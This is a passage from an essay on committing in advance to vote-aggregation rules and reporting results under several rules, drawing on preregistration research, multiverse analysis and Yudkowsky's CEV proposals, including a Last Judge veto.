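Early commitment doesn't make a bad rule good. The organisers could register a rule that picks the first option in alphabetical order, and Settle would win however people voted. If a rule reports X with probability 0.5 whether or not X is right, its report is no evidence about X, however early the organisers chose the rule. The 4-to-1 figure assumed a fairly accurate rule, and commitment only stops the organisers from weakening that evidence by choosing a rule after they see the results.

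Szollosi and colleagues make a similar point about psychology in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that a test is informative only if the statistical model corresponds closely to the theory behind it, and that registering a poor model does little to improve it. They also doubt that preregistration leads researchers to think of better theories. In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi say they would rather reward good arguments than any one method.

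*The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) describes researchers who preregistered a prediction about how seeing inequality affects support for redistribution. When the result came out in the opposite direction, they proposed the opposite theory to explain it. Similarly, if organisers commit to Borda and hope Settle wins, but Wait wins instead, they could explain why wise people were always going to choose Wait.

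The criticism succeeds against anyone who treats preregistration as a mark of quality, but it is less damaging to the case for committing to an aggregation rule. As Lakens notes, preregistration adds nothing when researchers and readers can both see that only one analysis is correct. No theory singles out one aggregation rule, so an organiser has a choice to exploit. A 2025 conference talk, *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies*, adds that many readers lack the time or skill to judge whether a theory is strong enough to make clear predictions. Similarly, few people who read about a meeting could judge whether an argument for plurality is a good reason or an excuse.

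An early date also doesn't prove that the organisers didn't know how the results would turn out. In the 1960s the psychologist David Bakan reported a colleague's suggestion that researchers post themselves a letter, so that the postmark would prove they had chosen their statistical test in advance. But suppose a poll before the meeting shows that Settle has the most enthusiasts and also the most opponents. An organiser who wants Settle to win can then commit to plurality at very little risk, and the postmark will be valid. Something similar may have happened in the cancer trials, if companies registered the trials they expected to succeed.

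It would be safer to let someone who hasn't seen the ballots, or any poll that predicts them, choose the rule after the vote. Journals can apply the same principle by asking reviewers to judge a paper with its results removed. Rubin points out that this doesn't require preregistration.

Even if the organisers choose the rule in complete ignorance, they still control the rest of the meeting. Three examples show what they could do at the invented meeting:

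- They have committed to plurality and want Stay to win. They divide Settle into "settle nearby stars" and "settle distant stars". If its 40 supporters split evenly, Stay wins with 35 first places.
- They have committed to pairwise majority and want Settle to win. They replace 11 of the 60 people who would put it last with 11 who would put it first, which gives Settle a majority of 51.
- They want Wait to lose, so they describe it in the questionnaire as "doing nothing for centuries".

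Registering the options, the guest list and the questionnaire in advance would stop the organisers from changing them after the first day's discussion, but it would not make them less biased. To find the bias, readers need to see the questionnaire and know how the organisers recruited people.

Some of this judging can happen before the meeting. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar subjects. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty. Reviewers of registered reports can criticise the design while it can still be changed, and this criticism may explain the higher ratings as much as the commitment does. Organisers could get the same benefit by sending their questionnaire and options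 to people with opposing views before the meeting.

### Who needs the commitment

A researcher who has the complete ballots, the questionnaire and a list of every vote can ignore when the organisers chose plurality. The timing matters to a journalist who has only a press release, or an AI developer who finds "participants favoured Settle" in a review of fifty meetings, because they don't know which other rules the organisers tried or whether those rules gave the same answer.

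Suppose such a reader thinks it equally likely that the organisers committed to one rule and that they chose freely among three independent ones. A report that X won then favours X by 2.6 to 1. The ratio returns to 4 to 1 if a dated document names the rule, the organisers chose it without knowing the results, and someone has checked that the report follows it. Public commitment also helps organisers who would never have picked a rule to suit themselves, because without it readers have to discount their results for what less scrupulous organisers might have done.

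Organisers may also be more influenced by the results than they think. Nosek and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, say that preregistration reduces "unnoticed flexibility". An organiser who sees Settle at the top of a chart of first choices may report it as the winner without realising there was a rule to choose.

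## Changing the rule afterwards and reporting under several rules

Suppose the organisers of the invented meeting committed to plurality in good faith, and Settle has won although 60 of the hundred participants put it last. Or suppose they committed to pairwise majority for Cederborg's population, in which 51 percent of people would mildly like an AI to hurt the other 49 percent. They can accept the result as a discovery about what people want, or decide the rule was bad and replace it. The commitment is worthless if they replace the rule whenever they dislike the result, but if they never replace it, they may have to report something absurd because they chose a bad rule months earlier.

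### A discovery or a fault

How strongly a shocking result counts against a rule depends on how often a sound rule would also produce one. Suppose the organisers see a 10 percent chance that their rule is faulty, and think a faulty rule would produce a shocking result half the time. If a sound rule would do so 1 percent of the time, a shocking result raises the probability of a fault to about 85 percent, but if a sound rule would do so as often as a faulty one, the probability stays at 10 percent.

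In the 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky expects even a good extrapolation to shock us. He imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the country in 2000. He thinks most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considers it guaranteed that something about humanity's far future would horrify people today, because things will get better in ways they can't yet appreciate. If he is right, horror at the results of a study of the far future is weak evidence that the study is faulty, though it would be stronger evidence in a study of local taxes.

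The organisers can learn more by showing a colleague the ballots with the options renamed X, Y and Z, and saying which one the rule picked. In the plurality case, the colleague can still object that 60 people put the winner last. In Cederborg's case, the colleague sees only that X beat everything else by 51 to 49, which looks normal. The objection there is to what the option would do to people, which is a good reason not to carry it out but doesn't show that the majority wanted something else.

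Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, writes that he would decline to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them, and that a CEV has no moral authority over his opinions. Researchers can likewise report that an option won under their rule and add that nobody should act on it.

Cederborg's case might still persuade the organisers that pairwise majority is a bad rule, because it ignores how much the minority would suffer. But they could have learned this before the vote by trying the rule on made-up ballots, including ones that express monstrous preferences. Organisers who test a rule this way before committing to it will find many of the faults that would otherwise surprise them later.

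### Moral hazard and debugging

An extrapolation is much harder to test in advance, because nobody knows what it will produce until an AI runs it. In his later summary, Yudkowsky illustrates the dilemma by imagining that the ancient Greeks built a CEV. If they look at the result before acting on it, they may be horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. If they refuse on principle to look, an unforeseen error may turn their world into paperclips. Looking helps them debug the system, but it also creates a moral hazard, the temptation to replace humanity's wishes with their own.

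Yudkowsky's compromise is to let someone see the outcome and answer only yes or no. The 2004 paper calls this person the Last Judge, whom the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. In the later summary, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw. The programmers can stop the process but can't adjust it.

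But programmers who can keep starting again could use an off switch to steer the outcome, rejecting one definition of humanity's wishes after another until they reached a result they liked. Yudkowsky calls searching through acceptable solutions for one that suits you especially well "gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. He would allow at least three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the influence in one choice between two equal possibilities, so choosing among *n* possibilities gives log₂ *n* bits. Sixteen tries would give 4 bits, and Yudkowsky says one should be extremely reluctant to go through that many.

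Each extra try increases the programmers' chance of getting the result they want, just as each extra rule increased the organiser's chance when the organiser could choose the rule after the vote.

Yudkowsky would try a few definitions of what humanity "wants", provided that the search looks only for coherence and doesn't force people to agree. He adds that the search should cover few possibilities and stop at the first adequate one instead of looking for the best, and that a Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense.

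Repeatedly revising the rule until it passes a check is a problem even if the programmers are honest. Yudkowsky warns in the later summary that if a project needed a dozen attempts to define CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose a good team's definitions are sound half the time and a poor team's once in a hundred times, and the project is equally likely to have either team. A check passes every sound definition and rejects nine out of ten flawed ones. If the first attempt passes, it is sound with probability 77 percent. If eleven attempts fail and the twelfth passes, the probability is about 9 percent, because a team that fails that often is almost certainly a poor one.

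The later summary also proposes a check with a single fallback. The AI works out the extrapolated wishes of everyone on Earth, then those of the project's contributors, who may only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would seize power and ignore everyone else's welfare. The contributors vote again, and the AI shuts down if they reject the second result too. This gives three possible outcomes, the same number as Yudkowsky's three tries. He also has the contributors judge the first result without considering whether the fallback might suit them better, so that they reject it only if it is too horrible in itself.

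### What carries over to a study

Most of this caution exists because an AI might act irrevocably on the result. A misread survey does less damage because the ballots still exist and someone can publish a correction. Organisers can therefore publish both the result under the rule they committed to and a revised one, whereas the programmers of a CEV could implement only one result.

The limit on tries does carry over. An organiser who rejects plurality and then a runoff before settling on the Borda rule has had three tries, and readers who see only the last can't allow for the first two. The fallback check also suggests that whoever decides whether the committed rule failed should not know what the replacement would select.

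Researchers who preregister their studies have conventions for changing a plan. The Center for Open Science's *Answering your preregistration questions* permits amendments until the outcomes are known. After that, researchers can still run other analyses but must label them exploratory. Willroth and Atherton (2024) list ordinary reasons for changing a plan, such as errors in data collection, new methods, reviewers' requests and typos that change the meaning. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) also lists missing information and assumptions that turn out to be false, and it judges each change by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. Replacing an aggregation rule that fails on the actual ballots could make the conclusion more valid but the test less severe, so readers need to know about both effects.

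Many researchers depart from their plans and don't report this systematically, if at all, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*. Even an honest report may be hard to verify. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a fictional researcher, Reggie, who recruits extra participants and removes some data before analysing any of it. He discloses everything, but readers have only his word that he made the changes before he saw the results. The post recommends registering a study in stages, so that each change has its own date and explanation.

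A change to an aggregation rule can correct an error, fill a gap or replace the rule. If a spreadsheet gave 2 points to last choices instead of first choices, correcting it restores the rule the organisers committed to. If the plan didn't cover ties and one occurs, they have to fill the gap, and they can report the result under each reasonable way of handling ties. If the plan was clear but they now think another rule is better, they have a new hypothesis. They should report the result under the original rule first and the new result second, with the reason for the change and a list of every rule they tried.

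### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Organisers can avoid many of these changes by committing to a set of rules and reporting the result under each. Scientists use a similar method for other choices in data analysis. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, point out that researchers can usually build many reasonable data sets from the same raw data, depending on how they group answers or exclude participants. In a multiverse analysis, they run the same test on each data set.

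Steegen and colleagues examine two studies of whether fertility affects women's religious and political views differently depending on whether they are single. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single, and whom to leave out. In the first study, of 275 women, they found a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues collected alternative choices, mostly from the same research group's other papers, and combined them into 120 data sets. Only 7 of these gave a significant effect, compared with 88 of 210 for the second study.

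Preregistration would not have revealed this. The researchers could have registered their original choices, obtained the same p-value of 0.012, and never learned that most other reasonable choices gave a different result. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) argue in *Specification Curve* that if several valid analyses lead to different conclusions, a plan with a single analysis commits researchers blindly to one of them. They suggest registering the whole set of analyses instead.

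A specification curve is a chart of the estimates from every reasonable analysis, in order of size, with the choices behind each estimate marked underneath. Simonsohn and colleagues drew one for a much-disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They ran 1,728 analyses, and the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Only 37 of the analyses supported the original finding. They also describe a test of the whole curve, in which a computer shuffles the hurricanes' names many times, repeats all the analyses, and counts how often chance alone produces a similar curve.

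These methods also show which choices matter most, and researchers can sometimes then eliminate one. Steegen and colleagues found that much of the variation came from the ambiguous answer about dating. A clearer question would have reduced the 120 data sets to 40. Similarly, if everyone at a meeting ranked every option, researchers would not have to choose between versions of the Borda rule for incomplete ballots.

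### Who chooses the set

However, someone still has to choose the set of analyses, and can choose it to get a particular answer. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which analyses are reasonable. They don't expect a specification curve to end that debate, but they do expect it to show whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have just reported different ones from a set they both accept.

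This has already happened in research on teenagers and digital technology. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe the case in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* One team ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Another team objected to some of the choices, ran its own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

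In a large set of analyses, bad ones can also obscure good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, imagine five decisions with two options each, where one option is always better justified. Of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, only one (about 3 percent) uses the better-justified option every time. Averaging all 32 would give very little information about the result of the best analysis. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend combining options freely only when there is good reason to think them equivalent, and treating the whole exercise as exploratory when researchers are unsure.

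Whether different aggregation rules are equivalent options depends on the reading. On the estimating reading, a disagreement between plurality and the Borda rule is a sign of uncertainty about one answer. On the defining reading, the two rules answer different questions, so their disagreement doesn't make either answer uncertain. Rohrer and colleagues make a similar point about the study of footballers and red cards, where the teams' results vary much less if one keeps only the analyses that plausibly address the same question.

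Counting the rules that favour each option is also unreliable, because the count depends on which rules the organisers include. At the invented meeting, Wait wins under two of the four usual rules. If the organisers add minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, which all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, Wait wins under five of seven. If they instead add three scoring rules that make a second place worth 5, 10 and 15 percent of a first, Settle wins under four of seven. Neither addition provides new information about the participants. Rohrer and colleagues describe this mistake as an "illusion of probability", in which a result seems more likely to be correct because more analyses produce it. As an alternative, they discuss treating a result as possible if even one justified analysis produces it. Settle, Stay and Wait would then all remain possible, provided that plurality and the runoff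 are justified rules for the question.

The objection is strong against anyone who presents a set of rules as neutral, but weaker against a table that names each rule and its winner. A reader who rejects plurality can ignore that row, and one who wants another rule can add it if the organisers have published the ballots. The organisers can also let others help choose the rules. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) describes a procedure in which many researchers propose the analyses. For a meeting, the organisers could ask people who hope for different outcomes to nominate rules before the vote, and include every rule backed by a serious argument.

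Someone may still think of a good rule after the vote. In *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, Nettle recommends registering a primary analysis and some alternatives, and adding any later ideas with a note that they came later.

### Putting weights on the rules

A table of winners doesn't show how seriously the organisers take each rule. If a reader needs one summary, they can give the rules weights, as in the earlier formula for the probability that an option is the collective preference. Suppose they put 0.3 on the Borda rule, 0.3 on pairwise majority, 0.2 on plurality and 0.2 on the runoff. If they treat the hundred rankings as if these were already the extrapolated ones, each rule has a certain winner, and they only have to add up the weights:

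| Option | Rules that choose it | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Borda, pairwise majority | 0.6 |
| Settle | Plurality | 0.2 |
| Stay | Runoff | 0.2 |

Dividing the 0.6 differently between Borda and pairwise majority would not change these totals, but it could if the options were different. If the organisers added "Stay, but send robotic probes", the near-duplicate from the earlier example, Stay would become the Borda winner and the winners under the other three rules would not change. The totals would then be 0.5 for Stay, 0.3 for Wait and 0.2 for Settle. The organisers therefore need to give each rule its own weight.

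Uncertainty about the extrapolated rankings also changes the totals. Suppose there is an even chance that six Settle supporters would have the second thoughts described earlier, which would make Stay the plurality winner. The other rules would choose the same options as before. Plurality's weight of 0.2 is then split equally between Stay and Settle, which gives Wait 0.6, Stay 0.3 and Settle 0.1.

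The 0.6 for Wait comes entirely from uncertainty about the rule, so more evidence about people's wishes would not reduce that uncertainty. Someone who was certain of the Borda rule but only 60 percent sure what people would want on reflection would also give Wait 0.6, but could hope to become more certain by collecting such evidence. The organisers should therefore publish the winner under each rule beside the totals, so that readers can see where the uncertainty comes from and substitute their own weights.

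Equal weights are not neutral either. Steegen and colleagues suggest that one could average the p-values in a multiverse and interpret the average as the p-value of a study that picked its analysis at random. Similarly, giving the four rules equal weight is equivalent to an organiser picking one at random, which gives Wait a probability of 0.5 and the other options 0.25 each. Adding three near-copies of one rule would change these probabilities. An organiser can also adjust weights after seeing the ballots as easily as switch rules, so the report should record when the weights were set as well.

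### A sample commitment

The organisers of the invented meeting, who hope for Settle, could have deposited the following document with an outside archive before the first ballot.

- Target: the option that the hundred participants collectively prefer after a week of deliberation. The organisers offer this as proxy evidence about humanity's collective extrapolated preference, with each person's wishes extrapolated before anyone combines them. They don't claim to have measured that preference.
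- Hypothesis: the participants collectively prefer Settle.
- Reading: the rule is part of what "collectively prefer" means. The weights below express the organisers' confidence about which rule people ought to use for this question.
- Data: each participant ranks Settle, Stay and Wait in secret on the first, fourth and last days. Only the last ballot decides the result. The organisers will publish the number of people who gave each ranking on each day, and how many moved from one ranking to another.
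- Incomplete ballots: if someone ranks only one option, it gets 2 Borda points and the other two get half a point each. The ballot does not count in a contest between the two unranked options. The organisers will leave out blank ballots and report how many there were.
- Rules: Borda with 2, 1 and 0 points (weight 0.3), pairwise majority (0.3), plurality (0.2), and a runoff between the two options with the most first places unless one has a majority (0.2). One table will show the winner under each rule and the total weight for each option.
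- Cycles and ties: if no option beats both of the others, the organisers will publish the margins and divide the weight of pairwise majority equally among the options that lose no contest, or among all three if each loses one. If options tie under another rule, they will divide its weight equally. If a tie leaves the runoff's finalists unclear, they will count every possible final and give each an equal share of the weight.
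- Evidence against the hypothesis: if Settle's total weight is 0.5 or less, the organisers will report that the hypothesis failed, even if Settle has the most first places.
- Evidence against extending the result to extrapolated preferences: if more than ten people change their first choice between the fourth and last days, the organisers will say that opinions were still changing.
- Amendments before the first ballot: the organisers may change anything by depositing a new dated version with reasons. Earlier versions stay public.
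- Amendments after the first ballot: the organisers may correct only counts that depart from this document. Any other analysis goes in a second table with the heading "Chosen after the vote", which gives the reason for it and lists every rule they tried.
- Outside check: a person with no stake in the result will see the last ballots with the options renamed X, Y and Z, and will answer yes or no to one question, whether the first table needs a warning that a rule has behaved absurdly. The organisers will publish the answer but may not remove the table.

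With the hundred ballots from the meeting, Settle would have a total weight of 0.2, so the organisers would have to report that their hypothesis had failed. They could still say that more people put Settle first than any other option. If they decided afterwards that plurality deserved more weight, they could argue for that above the second table, where readers would see that plurality's weight had to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.5 for the hypothesis to succeed.
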